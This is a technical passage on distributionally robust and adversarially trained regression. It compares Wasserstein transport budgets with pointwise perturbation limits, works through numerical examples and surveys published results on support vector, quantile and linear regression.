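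Both methods can nevertheless select the same function. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that no transport budget produces a squared penalty, but they cite a result for classification by which the squared and unsquared norms have the same solutions once their weights are matched. The reasoning carries over to regression. A function that minimises the average loss plus either penalty also has the smallest average loss among all functions that are no steeper. Comparing the slopes of the two penalties at a solution w shows which budget matches a given C:

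μ = √(1 + ‖w‖²)/C.

If training with C = 10 returned ‖w‖ = 0.75, the same function would minimise the worst-case mean loss for a budget of 0.125. (With outcomes fixed, the match can fail at w = 0, where the unsquared norm has a kink.)

This gives users of ordinary training a reason to think that their predictor is robust in some respect, but the training determines the implied budget, which may not resemble the shift they expect. The minimised value of the ordinary objective is also not a bound on the worst-case mean loss, because it contains the wrong penalty. To obtain a bound, they can add μ‖(w, −1)‖\* for the budget of interest to the average loss.

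The equivalence also has little bearing on the chance of misprediction. For given residuals, a smaller dual norm lowers the worst-case risk. But the penalty is the same whether the examples lie near the edge of the band or in its middle, while the worst-case risk differs greatly between the two.

### Bounded data

The adversary's most damaging distributions may contain impossible values. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues mention pixel intensities, which have a known range, and blood glucose, which cannot be negative. Excluding impossible values removes distributions from the ball, so the formula remains an upper bound but may exceed the true worst case.

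Suppose that physical limits keep every residual in the ten-point example at or below 0.70 in size. The adversary can then move point 10 only from 0.60 to 0.70, which uses 0.008 of the budget and adds 0.01 to the mean loss. The next best target is point 9, where moving from 0.45 to 0.70 takes a distance of 0.2 and adds 0.20 to the loss per unit of mass. The remaining 0.012 of the budget moves a mass of 0.06 and adds another 0.012 to the mean loss. The worst-case mean loss is 0.032, compared with the formula's 0.035. The gap widens as the budget grows. At μ = 0.2, the formula gives 0.26, although the mean loss can never exceed 0.20.

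For a convex range, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues replace the formula with a convex program, so exact training remains practical. The program has a multiplier λ on the transport budget and two lists of extra variables for each training example, one for each side of the band. If all the extra variables are zero, λ must be at least ‖(w, −1)‖\* and the program reduces to the formula. Positive values allow a smaller λ, but they add a penalty proportional to the room the example has left before it reaches the limits, so the penalty is small for examples close to the limits. In the example with the residual limit, the best λ is 1 instead of 1.25.

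Some limits on the data leave the formula exact. For example, if the data cannot be negative and w = −0.75, the adversary raises residuals fastest by increasing the input and the outcome together, and it can do so indefinitely.

### Kernels

With a kernel, the regression function is linear in the features φ(u) but not in the inputs u. The adversary's moves can therefore be measured in either the feature space or the input space, and the results differ.

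If the adversary can move (φ(u), y) freely in feature space, the formula still applies, and the worst-case mean loss is the original mean loss plus μ√(1 + ‖w‖²). Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that training can minimise this worst-case loss using only the kernel. The learned function is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training inputs, and ‖w‖² is a double sum of products of those weights and the kernel values between training inputs.

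Most points in feature space do not come from any input. Under a Gaussian kernel every φ(u) has length 1, because K(u, u) = 1, but the adversary in feature space may choose vectors of any length. A budget in feature space is also hard to interpret, since users know how far a sensor may drift in degrees or volts but not how far φ may move.

For a ball in input space, what matters is how fast the regression function f can change with the inputs. Take the Gaussian kernel K(u, u′) = exp(−|u − u′|²/σ²), where σ sets its width. The squared distance between the features of two inputs is

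‖φ(u) − φ(u′)‖² = K(u, u) − 2K(u, u′) + K(u′, u′) = 2 − 2 exp(−|u − u′|²/σ²).

Since 1 − exp(−x) is at most x, the right-hand side is at most 2|u − u′|²/σ². The change in f is w·(φ(u) − φ(u′)), which is at most ‖w‖ times the distance between the features. This bounds the Lipschitz constant of f:

Lip(f) ≤ √2 ‖w‖/σ.

With the Euclidean norm on inputs and outcome together, the worst-case mean loss is then at most the original mean loss plus μ√(1 + 2‖w‖²/σ²). For ‖w‖ = 2 and σ = 1, the added term is 3μ.

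Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also convert an input-space budget into a feature-space budget, but their general rule is looser here. It multiplies the budget by √2 and by the larger of √2/σ and 1, which would give about 4.5μ for the same numbers.

Even the tighter bound can be well above the true worst case. Under a Gaussian kernel, the feature vectors of two inputs are never more than √2 apart, so f cannot change by more than √2‖w‖ however far an input moves. Moving a little mass very far therefore helps the adversary only if the outcome moves, and over long distances such a move adds at most one unit of loss per unit of distance. With this strategy the adversary can always raise the mean loss by μ, or by an amount arbitrarily close to it, so the true rise in the numerical case lies between μ and 3μ.

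The Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak where its two inputs coincide, so a small change in an input can cause a much larger move in feature space. For small budgets, the resulting bound on the mean loss grows with the square root of μ. Polynomial kernels of degree two or more satisfy the condition for converting a distance between inputs into a bound on distance in feature space only if the inputs are bounded.

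### ν-support vector regression

Apart from its steepness term, the training program with an adjustable half-width γ minimises γ + (mean loss)/ν, where ν = 1/(ρN). The minimum of this sum over γ is the conditional value-at-risk of the residual sizes, which here is the average of the largest fraction ν of them.

Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the effect of a type-1 budget on this average:

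worst-case average of the largest fraction ν = original average + (μ/ν)‖(w, −1)‖\*.

For ν = 0.2 in the ten-point example, the two largest residuals are 0.60 and 0.45, and their average is 0.525. With a budget of 0.02, the adversary raises this average by 0.125 to 0.65 by moving point 10 to a residual of 0.85. Small values of ν make the average very sensitive to the budget. In the sinc experiment with 500 points and ρ = 0.05, ν is 0.04, so each unit of budget would be multiplied by 25.

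The added term does not contain γ, so for given w and b, the same half-width minimises both the worst-case cost and the ordinary cost. Training against a type-1 budget can make the function flatter, but it does not add a safety margin to the band around it. The edge of the band still runs through the examples, where a small budget raises the risk most.

### Budgets of type p

A type-p budget with p above 1 penalises long moves more heavily, so the type-1 formula remains an upper bound, but it is generally no longer exact for the ε-insensitive loss. With a type-2 budget of 0.02 in the ten-point example, the adversary does best by moving point 10 by 0.063. This raises the mean loss from 0.01 to about 0.018, compared with 0.035 under the type-1 formula.

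The reason is that concentrating the budget on fewer points now reduces the total distance they can be moved, and moving points deep inside the band raises the loss too little to justify the budget it uses. If a fraction F of the mass is outside the band and the budget is too small to make inside points worth moving, the rise is μ‖(w, −1)‖\* times F^(1−1/p). The factor F^(1−1/p) is 0.32 in the example. It equals 1 for every F when p = 1, and for every p when all the mass is outside the band.

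Wu and colleagues prove that, among convex losses with p > 1, a penalty of the form constant × μ × dual norm is exact for all centres and budgets only if the loss is linear or an absolute value, up to shifts and scaling. The ε-insensitive loss meets this condition only at ε = 0, when the band has no width and every point contributes at full slope.

They recover an exact formula by raising the loss to the same power as the distance. For the ε-insensitive loss and a type-p budget,

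(worst-case mean of lossᵖ)^(1/p) = (original mean of lossᵖ)^(1/p) + μ‖(w, −1)‖\*.

With p = 2, the root mean squared loss in the example rises from 0.0316 to 0.0566, and the mean squared loss rises from 0.0010 to 0.0032.

A general result by Wu and colleagues implies that the penalty for ν-support vector regression still has a simple form for every p, namely μ‖(w, −1)‖\* divided by ν^(1/p). With ν = 0.2 and a type-2 budget of 0.02, the average of the two largest residuals rises from 0.525 to 0.581. The fraction of mass worth moving is always ν, whereas with a fixed half-width it varies with the data.

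### Quantile regression

Quantile regression predicts a level that the outcome stays below with a chosen probability a, such as 0.9. Two such predictions, for example at a = 0.05 and a = 0.95, enclose a band. The method uses the check loss, which is a times the amount by which the outcome exceeds the prediction, or 1 − a times the amount by which it falls short.

Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, solve the training problem for budgets of every type. The worst-case problem has the same optimal value and the same weights w as minimising the mean check loss plus c μ‖(w, −1)‖\*. The constant c is the larger of a and 1 − a for p = 1. For finite p above 1, with q = p/(p − 1), it is

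c = (a^q (1 − a) + a(1 − a)^q)^(1/q),

and for p = ∞, where the budget caps the longest move, it is 2a(1 − a).

When p is above 1, however, the offset needs a correction of (μ/q)(a^q − (1 − a)^q) c^(1−q) ‖(w, −1)‖\*. The constants for a = 0.9 are as follows.

| Type of budget | Penalty, in units of μ‖(w, −1)‖\* | Upward correction of the intercept, in the same units |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
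| p = 2 | 0.3 | 1.33 |
| p = ∞ | 0.18 | 0.8 |

For p = 2, the correction comes from how the adversary shifts the residuals in the worst case. In the units of the table, it raises the largest tenth by 3 and lowers the rest by a third. This opens a gap between the two groups, and the corrected intercept lies in the middle of that gap. For quantile levels below one half, the correction is downward, so a band between a low and a high quantile becomes wider. A type-1 budget produces no correction, just as it does not change the half-width in support vector regression.

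The result depends on being able to choose the intercept. If the intercept is fixed, the additive formula fails for p above 1 unless a is one half. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, up to shifts and scaling, the check loss is the only convex loss for which optimising the intercept restores an additive penalty.

Their experiments compare the corrected intercept with the one from the same penalty without the correction, and with plain quantile regression. The simulated data had 30 inputs and normal noise with standard deviation 5, and the budget was 1/√N. At a = 0.9 the ideal intercept is 6.41, the 90% quantile of the noise. The results for p = 2 were:

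| Training examples | With correction | Penalty only | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.21 | 4.44 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 7.63 | 5.40 | 5.11 |
| 200 | 7.73 | 6.12 | 6.00 |

Plain quantile regression set the level too low, especially with few examples, and adding the penalty alone corrected only part of the error. With 200 examples, the correction set the level 1.32 too high, while the penalty alone left it 0.28 too low. The corrected version still had the lower check loss on 10,000 test points, with a clear advantage at 50 and 100 examples and a smaller one at 200. At a = 0.9, an outcome above the predicted level adds nine times as much loss per unit as one below it, so erring upward adds less loss.

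The size of the correction depends heavily on the weights. They were random numbers between 1 and 5, which gave the weight vector a length of about 17, so even the budget of 0.07 for 200 examples moved the intercept by 1.6. The norm also matters. In another experiment, with a = 0.7, moves were measured by their largest entry and the budget was type-1. This combination pushed the weights towards zero in small samples, and the predictor did little better than one that did not use the inputs.

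The test points came from the same distribution as the training examples, so the lower test loss is evidence that the correction helps when data are scarce. The experiments did not measure its benefit after a distribution shift.

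## How does this differ from moving every point by a fixed distance?

Research on attacks against predictors usually sets a fixed distance R instead of a transport budget. The adversary may move every data point, but none further than R. Withstanding moves of 0.02 is a different guarantee from withstanding a transport budget of 0.02, even though both numbers are lengths in the same norm.

### Pointwise risk and pointwise loss

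Campi and colleagues surround each data point with a region of places to which the adversary may move it. A point counts as adversarially mispredicted if any place in its region lies outside the band. They allow regions of any shape. If the region is a ball of radius R, the pointwise adversarial risk is the probability of drawing a point that a move of length at most R can push out of the band. Such a move changes the residual by at most R‖(w, −1)‖\*, so for a linear predictor

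pointwise adversarial risk = P{ |y − w·u − b| + R‖(w, −1)‖\* > γ }.

When every point can move by a fixed distance R, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk computed with a narrower band. In the ten-point example with R = 0.02, the half-width shrinks by 0.025 to 0.475. Point 9 has a residual of 0.45 and is still inside the band, so the risk stays at 0.1.

The pointwise adversarial loss replaces each residual by the largest one within reach:

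max(0, |y − w·u − b| + R‖(w, −1)‖\* − ε).

This raises the loss at point 10 from 0.10 to 0.125. The other nine losses remain zero, so the mean rises from 0.01 to 0.0125.

Pushing every point outward by the full R makes every residual as large as possible, so a single set of moves produces both worst cases, unlike with a type-1 budget.

### Separate limits and a shared limit

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, distinguish a bound on the perturbation of each data point from a bound on the average perturbation. Both adversaries in the example can move the data by 0.02 on average. The pointwise adversary can move each point by at most 0.02 and cannot transfer unused movement to another point. Point 9 would have to move 0.04 to leave the band, and moving points 1 to 8 by 0.02 has no effect, so only moving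 point 10 adds to the loss. The transport adversary can use the movement wasted on the other points to move those nearest the edge further, and so reaches 0.325.

The pointwise adversary is a transport adversary whose budget is set in the type-∞ Wasserstein distance. This distance is the smallest number D for which some transport plan turns P into P′ without moving any mass further than D (apart from mass of probability zero). It is the limit of the type-p distance as p grows. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) use the type-∞ distance to define adversarial risk because it bounds how far any mass moves.

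For a linear predictor, the worst-case misprediction probability over distributions within type-∞ Wasserstein distance R of P equals the pointwise adversarial risk. Moving every point outward by R produces a distribution within that distance whose misprediction probability equals this risk. Conversely, any distribution within that distance has a transport plan that moves no point farther than R, so the plan can cause mispredictions only at points where the pointwise adversary could also cause them. The same argument works for the mean loss.

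If no point moves farther than μ, the average distance moved is also at most μ. The type-∞ ball of radius μ therefore lies inside the type-1 ball of the same radius, and the balls of every other type lie between them. So a pointwise adversary of radius μ can never cause more error than a type-1 adversary with budget μ, however error is measured.

| Type of budget, μ = 0.02 | Worst-case risk | Worst-case mean loss |
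|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.325 | 0.035 |
| p = 2 | 0.217 | 0.018 |
| p = 4 | 0.163 | 0.014 |
| p = ∞ (pointwise) | 0.100 | 0.0125 |

For the risk, the nearest-first plan is still best under every finite type, but moving a mass m by a distance d now uses m·dᵖ of the total budget μᵖ. With p = 2, the budget is 0.0004. Moving point 9 uses 0.1 × 0.04² = 0.00016, which leaves 0.00024. Moving all of point 8 would use 0.00144, so only a sixth of its mass leaves the band, and the risk is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.017, or about 0.217.

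The gap between the types widens as the budget shrinks. Suppose again that the mass inside the band and within a small distance t of its edge is ct. The calculation that gave a rise of √(2cμ) for type 1 gives

rise in risk ≈ ((p + 1)cᵖμᵖ)^(1/(p+1))

for type p, and cμ for type ∞. In the evenly spread version of the example, where c = 2.25, the rises are as follows.

| Budget μ | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type ∞ |
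|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| 0.0002 | 0.03 | 0.0085 | 0.00045 |

Against a pointwise adversary, a hundredfold smaller radius makes the rise a hundred times smaller, not just ten times as with type 1.

### When the equivalence holds

The two adversaries are equivalent only if they measure moves with the same norm and the region around each point is the full ball of radius R. If a faulty sensor can read too high but never too low, the region is one-sided. A type-∞ ball in the ordinary norm then includes distributions that the fault cannot produce, so it gives only an upper bound on the worst-case error.

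The remaining conditions require the sets involved to be measurable, so that they have a well-defined probability. The pointwise adversarial risk is the probability of all the points from which the adversary can reach a given set. Pydi and Jog, who study classification, show that this collection of points is not always Borel measurable, even when the given set is. They also cite earlier work showing that it is measurable when the given set is open or closed. The outside of a prediction band is open whenever the regression function is continuous, so the problem does not arise for linear predictors or those with continuous kernels.

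*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) extends the duality theory to type ∞ for general losses, under a condition called the interchangeability principle. Roughly, averaging the worst value at each point must give the same result as choosing a worst position for all the points at once and then averaging. The equivalence itself dates back to at least 2017. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) lists six papers that state it.

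Whether the edge belongs to the band also matters here, although it made no difference with a type-1 budget. At R = 0.04, the adversary can move point 9 exactly to the edge, which counts as inside the band, so the pointwise risk is 0.1. Any larger R raises it to 0.2.

### Which adversary fits which situation

A limit on how far each point can move suits errors with a guaranteed maximum, such as those of a sensor accurate to within 0.02, or those introduced by an attacker who has to keep each altered reading close to the true one to avoid detection. It also suits the drifting sensor that adds 0.02 to every outcome, where the pointwise value exactly equals the true risk.

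In a changed population, most cases may be the same as before while a few are nothing like the old ones. Suppose that one case in a hundred moves a distance of 2, to a place at least 2 away from all ten points. The type-1 distance is then 0.02, but the type-∞ distance is 2. Only 1% of the mass has moved, so the risk is at most 0.11. A pointwise adversary with R = 2 can push out all ten points, since the furthest is only 0.40 from the edge, and this makes the risk 1. The type-1 bound of 0.325 is also loose, but it is still informative.

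A pointwise limit describes a flight simulator's error well if the simulator is slightly wrong everywhere. If it reproduces ordinary flight accurately but fails near a stall, a transport budget suits it better, because the largest discrepancy is big while the average is small.

Some users face both problems, for instance when they measure a new population with imperfect sensors. Selvi and colleagues handle this combination for logistic regression, a method for predicting one of two classes. They first apply the pointwise attack to the loss, which remains convex and Lipschitz, and then apply a type-1 budget. The same construction works for support vector regression, because the pointwise attack only reduces ε by R‖(w, −1)‖\*. With R = 0.02 and μ = 0.02 in the example, the worst-case mean loss is 0.0125 + 0.025 = 0.0375.

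The word "Wasserstein" can also describe a pointwise attack, in which each data point has its own limit instead of sharing a transport budget with the rest of the data. In work on image classifiers, for example, "Wasserstein adversarial examples" are images altered by moving brightness between the pixels of a single image.

### When only the inputs may move

Pointwise attacks usually leave the outcome unchanged. Campi and colleagues note that the typical task is to estimate a true value from corrupted inputs, and that corrupting an input does not change that value. The matching transport adversary has infinite κ, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) also uses this adversary. As before, ‖w‖\* replaces ‖(w, −1)‖\*, so 1.25 becomes 0.75 in the example.

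| Type of budget, μ = 0.02, inputs only | Worst-case risk | Worst-case mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.267 | 0.025 |
| p = 2 | 0.190 | 0.0147 |
| p = ∞ (pointwise) | 0.100 | 0.0115 |

A predictor with w = 0 ignores the inputs, so no adversary in this table can increase its error. Treating it as immune is reasonable when the inputs are tampered readings, but can mislead when the population has changed, because the outcomes may have changed too.

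### Pointwise training widens the band

Adversarial training fits a predictor to the worst versions of the training examples instead of the examples themselves. For support vector regression, this means that the program must include a constraint for every place in every region, which is infinitely many. Campi and colleagues keep a finite selection of places for each example, an approach that works for regions of any shape. If the region is a ball and the predictor linear, the dual norm covers all the places at once, and the constraints become

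|yᵢ − w·uᵢ − b| + R‖(w, −1)‖\* − γ ≤ ξᵢ.

Substituting γ′ = γ − R‖(w, −1)‖\* turns these constraints back into the ordinary ones with half-width γ′ and adds R‖(w, −1)‖\* to the objective. This requires ρN > 1, so that γ′ does not become negative. In the sinc experiment, with ρ = 0.05 and 500 points, ρN is 25. Pointwise training is therefore ordinary training with a norm penalty, after which the band expands by R‖(w, −1)‖\* on each side, or 0.025 for w = 0.75 and R = 0.02.

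A type-1 budget produces a penalty of the same form but does not expand the tube. Pointwise training does expand it, putting the tube's edge a distance R beyond the examples it would otherwise run through. This expansion is a substantial advantage for a user worried about small shifts and the chance of misprediction.

### Adversarially trained linear regression

Most theory of pointwise training for regression concerns the squared loss and attacks on the inputs alone. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) reported two unexpected effects. If the size of a move is measured by its largest entry, training sets many weights to exactly zero. And if there are more weights than examples, training fits the examples perfectly for every radius below a threshold, not only as the radius approaches zero.

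Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, developed both findings. Their starting point is that the worst-case squared loss over the training examples equals

(1/N) Σ (|rᵢ| + R‖w‖\*)²,

where rᵢ is the residual of example i. Multiplying out the square gives the mean squared residual, plus 2R‖w‖\* times the mean residual size, plus R²‖w‖\*². The middle term resembles the lasso, a standard method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, the weights from the two methods were almost indistinguishable over a range of penalties.

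The lasso penalty has to match the noise level, which the user rarely knows. But in adversarial training, the mean residual size multiplies the penalty, so noisier data automatically receive a stronger one. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that, when moves are measured by their largest entry, the radius that gives the best error bounds does not depend on the noise variance. The square-root lasso, which minimises the root mean squared residual plus the lasso penalty, has the same property. Its inventors designed it for this purpose in 2011.

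### Budgets from type 2 to type ∞

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that these two methods are the ends of one family. Each member minimises the worst-case mean squared loss over a type-p Wasserstein ball around the training examples, where p ranges from 2 to ∞ and only the inputs can move. Values of p below 2 are excluded because the squared loss grows faster than the distance moved raised to the power p, which makes the worst case infinite for any nonzero w.

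Their first theorem gives the worst-case loss as the largest value of

(1/N) Σ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖\*)²

over all non-negative distances tᵢ whose p-th powers average at most μᵖ. This is the pointwise formula with a separate radius for each example, and the adversary decides how to divide the total among them. At p = ∞ every radius is μ. At p = 2 the best radii are proportional to the residuals, and the worst case is (root mean squared residual + μ‖w‖\*)². Minimising this gives the square-root lasso when the largest entry measures the moves.

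A budget of 0.02 raises the ten-point predictor's mean squared residual from 0.0913 to 0.1005 for type 2 and to 0.0988 for type ∞. The type-2 adversary moves point 10 by 0.040 and leaves point 1 in place. The two types differ much less here than for the risk, because every nonzero residual contributes to the squared loss and moving any point outward increases that loss.

Two further theorems bound the error when the true relationship is linear with weights w₀, plus noise. The error is the mean squared difference between the fitted and the true function at the training inputs. Let q = p/(p − 1), and let s be the q-th root of the mean q-th power of the noise sizes. If μ exceeds 2‖(1/N) Σ noiseᵢ·uᵢ‖/s, then

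error ≤ 6sμ‖w₀‖\* + 2μ²‖w₀‖\*².

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the condition, so the required budget does not depend on the noise level. For normal noise and m inputs no larger than M, a budget of KM√(log(m/η)/N) is enough with probability above 1 − 4η, where K is a constant that depends on the norm. The error then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. It shrinks as 1/N if each move is measured by its largest entry and the inputs are not too strongly correlated (a restricted eigenvalue condition). Both rates hold for every p in the family.

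The constants are large. In the first simulation below, the first bound is between 7 and 8 with 10,000 examples, η = 0.01 and the smallest permitted K. Predicting zero for every case would give an error of about 15. The bound shows how the error shrinks but gives little information about its size at realistic sample sizes.

The last two theorems describe extreme budgets. Training returns w = 0 exactly when

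μ ≥ ‖(1/N) Σ yᵢuᵢ‖ / (mean of |yᵢ|^q)^(1/q).

The numerator measures how strongly the inputs and outcomes vary together, and an adversary with a large enough budget can cancel that relationship. The threshold is lowest for p = 2, which has the strongest adversary in the family. Such a threshold depends on the outcomes staying fixed. If the adversary can move the outcomes too and the norm is Euclidean, the penalty is smooth at w = 0, and a finite budget does not in general reduce the weights to exactly zero.

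At the other extreme, with more weights than examples and linearly independent input vectors, small budgets leave the training data perfectly fitted. Among all perfect fits, training picks the one with the smallest ‖w‖\*. Let αᵢ be the rate at which this smallest norm changes with the outcome yᵢ. For p = ∞, missing example i by a small amount h adds 2μ‖w‖\*h/N to the worst-case loss and saves at most 2μ²‖w‖\*|αᵢ|h through a smaller norm. The perfect fit is therefore best as long as μ is at most 1/(N|αᵢ|) for every i. The same threshold applies to every p above 2. For p = 2 it is 1/(√N‖α‖), with the Euclidean length of α, which is at least as large and usually larger. A type-2 adversary can concentrate its budget on any example that the function misses, so missing one costs more. (If the rates are not unique, the theorem uses the choice of α that gives the highest threshold.)

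Stefansson and colleagues checked the theorems in simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞. They measured each move by its largest entry and used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Simulation | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fast rate | 10 independent inputs between −1 and 1; five weights of 3, five of 0 | Error fell as 1/N |
| Slow rate | 2 inputs with correlation 1 − 3/√N; weights 2 and −1; N from 4,096 to 10,240 | Error fell as 1/√N |
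| Extreme budgets | 30 examples, 60 normally distributed inputs | Perfect fit and zero weights on the predicted sides of the thresholds |

In the slow-rate simulation, the correlation between the inputs rises from 0.953 to 0.970 as N grows, which breaks the condition for the faster rate. Each of the two rate experiments averaged ten runs, and the choice of p made little difference to the error. Stefansson and colleagues leave open whether p matters more in other cases.

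They also compared two ways of solving the training problem. One poses it as a min-max problem over the weights and the adversary's moves and passes it to a general solver. The other alternates between updating the adversary's moves and solving a weighted least-squares problem. The worst-case losses from the two methods agreed to between six and eight decimal places. The second method was faster by several orders of magnitude for p = 2 and p = ∞, but only slightly faster for p = 3 and p = 6, where the worst-case loss has no closed form.

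The simulations measured error on unshifted data. The budgets in the error bounds shrink as the sample grows, but collecting more data would not reduce an expected sensor drift of 0.02. These results support adversarial training as a way to choose weights from limited data, but they do not test how the predictor performs after a shift.

The first theorem also does not carry over to prediction bands. It moves each example by a single distance. For the squared loss, splitting an example across several distances doesn't increase the worst-case error, because (|r| + t‖w‖\*)² is a concave function of tᵖ when p is at least 2. Gao and Kleywegt had shown that moving examples whole approximates the worst case in general and is exact for concave objectives. Splitting does help the adversary with prediction bands, because misprediction jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the band. In the ten-point example,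 with a type-2 budget and both inputs and outcome movable, moving the points whole gives a risk of 0.2, while the true worst case is 0.217.

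## Can pointwise robustness bound the error after a shift?

A transport budget of 0.02 harms the ten-point predictor more than pointwise moves of 0.02 do. But only a small share of the mass can move much farther than 0.02 under this budget, so a predictor that withstands larger pointwise moves has some protection against these shifts.

### The linking inequality

Campi and colleagues prove that, for every distribution P′ within budget μ of P and every radius R above zero,

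out-of-distribution risk ≤ pointwise adversarial risk at radius R + μ/R.

The proof starts with a transport plan that turns P into P′ with an average distance of at most μ. A pair (δ, δ′) is drawn from this plan, where δ is the original data point and δ′ is where it ends up. Suppose that δ′ lies outside the band.

If the move from δ to δ′ is no longer than R, then a move of length at most R can push δ out of the band. The pointwise adversarial risk is the probability of drawing such a point from P.

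The average distance moved is at most μ, so by Markov's inequality the probability that a pair moves farther than R is at most μ/R. Every misprediction under P′ comes from a short move or a long one, so the probability of misprediction is at most μ/R plus the term for short moves.

In some spaces no plan attains the lowest possible average, so Campi and colleagues use a plan whose average is at most μ + η, with η > 0, and then let η shrink to zero. Their version holds in any space with a distance. The argument requires only a rule for what counts as an error, not a linear predictor or a band. Since P′ does not appear on the right-hand side, the inequality also bounds the worst-case risk, and it still holds if the adversary inspects the trained band before choosing P′.

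### Choosing the radius

A larger R raises the pointwise risk and lowers μ/R. Since μ/R is 1 at R = μ, the radius has to be well above the budget for the bound to be informative. At R = 10μ, μ/R falls to 0.1, and at R = 100μ it falls to 0.01. With μ = 0.02, the ten-point example gives the following bounds.

| Radius R | Pointwise adversarial risk | μ/R | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.100 |
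| 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.367 |
| 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.425 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.950 |

The best radius is 0.12, which is six times the budget and equal to the distance of point 8 from the edge. As R increases between two such distances, the pointwise risk stays constant and μ/R falls, so with a finite list of points only their distances are worth trying. A radius slightly above 0.12 would add point 8 in full to the pointwise risk and raise the bound to 0.467.

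A user can also use the inequality to choose a band's width. If the user widens a linear predictor's band by R‖(w, −1)‖\* on each side, the wider band's pointwise risk at radius R equals the original band's risk under P. The wider band's risk after the shift is therefore at most the original band's risk under P plus μ/R. With μ = 0.02, limiting the added term to 0.1 requires R = 0.2, which widens the ten-point band from a half-width of 0.5 to 0.75 and guarantees a risk of at most 0.2. The exact worst case for the wider band is 0.133. Limiting the added term to 0.05 would require twice as much widening.

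### How much the bound overstates the worst case

The dual formula for the worst-case risk shows how loose the inequality is. The comparisons below are calculations from that formula, not published results.

Setting λ = 1/R in the dual formula gives the bound

μ/R + E[max(0, 1 − d/R)].

The linking inequality has the same first term, but it replaces the sloping function max(0, 1 − d/R) with a step function that equals 1 for every point closer to the edge than R. At R = 0.12, point 9 counts as 1 under the step function and 0.667 under the sloping function, so the bound is 0.367 instead of 0.333. At R = 0.16, the sloping function gives the exact value of 0.325, while the step function counts points 8 and 9 as 1 each and gives 0.425.

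The inequality describes an adversary that uses none of the budget for moves up to length R and only R for any longer move. With R = 0.12, this adversary moves point 9 out and still has the entire budget for other points, whereas the real adversary uses a fifth of the budget on point 9.

The bound is exact when all the mass that the real adversary moves starts at the same distance from the edge. In the example, this holds for budgets up to 0.004, where the adversary moves mass only from point 9. For larger budgets, the bound is no longer exact.

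| Budget μ | Exact worst-case risk | Best radius | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.200 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| 0.02 | 0.325 | 0.12 | 0.367 |
| 0.052 | 0.500 | 0.16 | 0.625 |
| 0.12 | 0.750 | 0.20 or 0.24 | 1.000 |

At a budget of 0.12 the bound is empty, although no adversary can push out more than three quarters of the mass.

Suppose P is continuous and has a mass of about ct inside the band within t of the edge. The inequality then adds cR + μ/R to the risk under P. This sum is smallest at R = √(μ/c), where it equals 2√(cμ). The true rise is √(2cμ), so the bound overstates it by a factor of √2. Doubling the budget in the exact worst-case calculation would overstate the rise by the same factor.

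In the evenly spread version of the example, where c = 2.25, a budget of 0.02 gives a best radius of 0.094 and a rise of 0.42, compared with a true rise of 0.30. Dividing the budget by 100 divides the best radius by only 10, to 0.0094. The ratio of R to μ grows from about 5 to about 47, so no fixed multiple of the budget is a good radius in general.

For any distribution, the inequality's bound on the rise, with the best choice of R, is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the true rise. Let B be this bound. For every R, the mass inside the band and less than R from the edge must be at least B − μ/R, since otherwise that R would give a bound below B. The adversary can move the least mass out of the band when this mass is exactly B − μ/R for R ≥ μ/B and zero for smaller R. Moving out all the mass up to a distance of eμ/B then uses exactly the budget μ and moves a mass of B(1 − 1/e), so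 the true rise is always at least B(1 − 1/e).

The inequality is less precise than the exact formula but simpler. The exact formula depends on how the distances to the edge are distributed under P, whereas the inequality depends only on the probability of a single event, which is easier to bound from a training set.

### Other budgets and the mean loss

For a type-p budget, applying the same proof to the p-th power of the distance replaces μ/R with (μ/R)ᵖ, which is smaller for every R above μ and so tightens the bound. In the example with a type-2 budget of 0.02, the best radius is again 0.12 and the bound is 0.228, close to the exact value of 0.217. As p grows, the added term tends to zero for every R above μ, leaving only the pointwise risk. This is consistent with the equivalence for type ∞.

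This approach does not give a useful bound on the mean loss. Markov's inequality limits how much mass moves farther than R, but not how far that mass moves. This is enough to bound the risk, because each misprediction counts as 1, regardless of its size. The loss on that mass has no upper limit, so bounding the mean loss requires the Lipschitz argument.

### Origins in chance-constrained optimisation

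The argument comes from work on chance constraints, which limit a decision's probability of failure to at most some α. Erdoğan and Iyengar studied ambiguous chance constraints, where the distribution is known only to lie near a given centre in the Prohorov metric. Two distributions are within Prohorov distance s if every set's probability under one is at most s plus the probability under the other of landing within s of that set.

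Chen and colleagues note that this approach relies on the Strassen–Dudley representation theorem. The theorem gives a transport plan in which a mass of at most s moves farther than s, so it serves the same purpose as Markov's inequality above. The risk is then at most the pointwise risk at radius s plus s.

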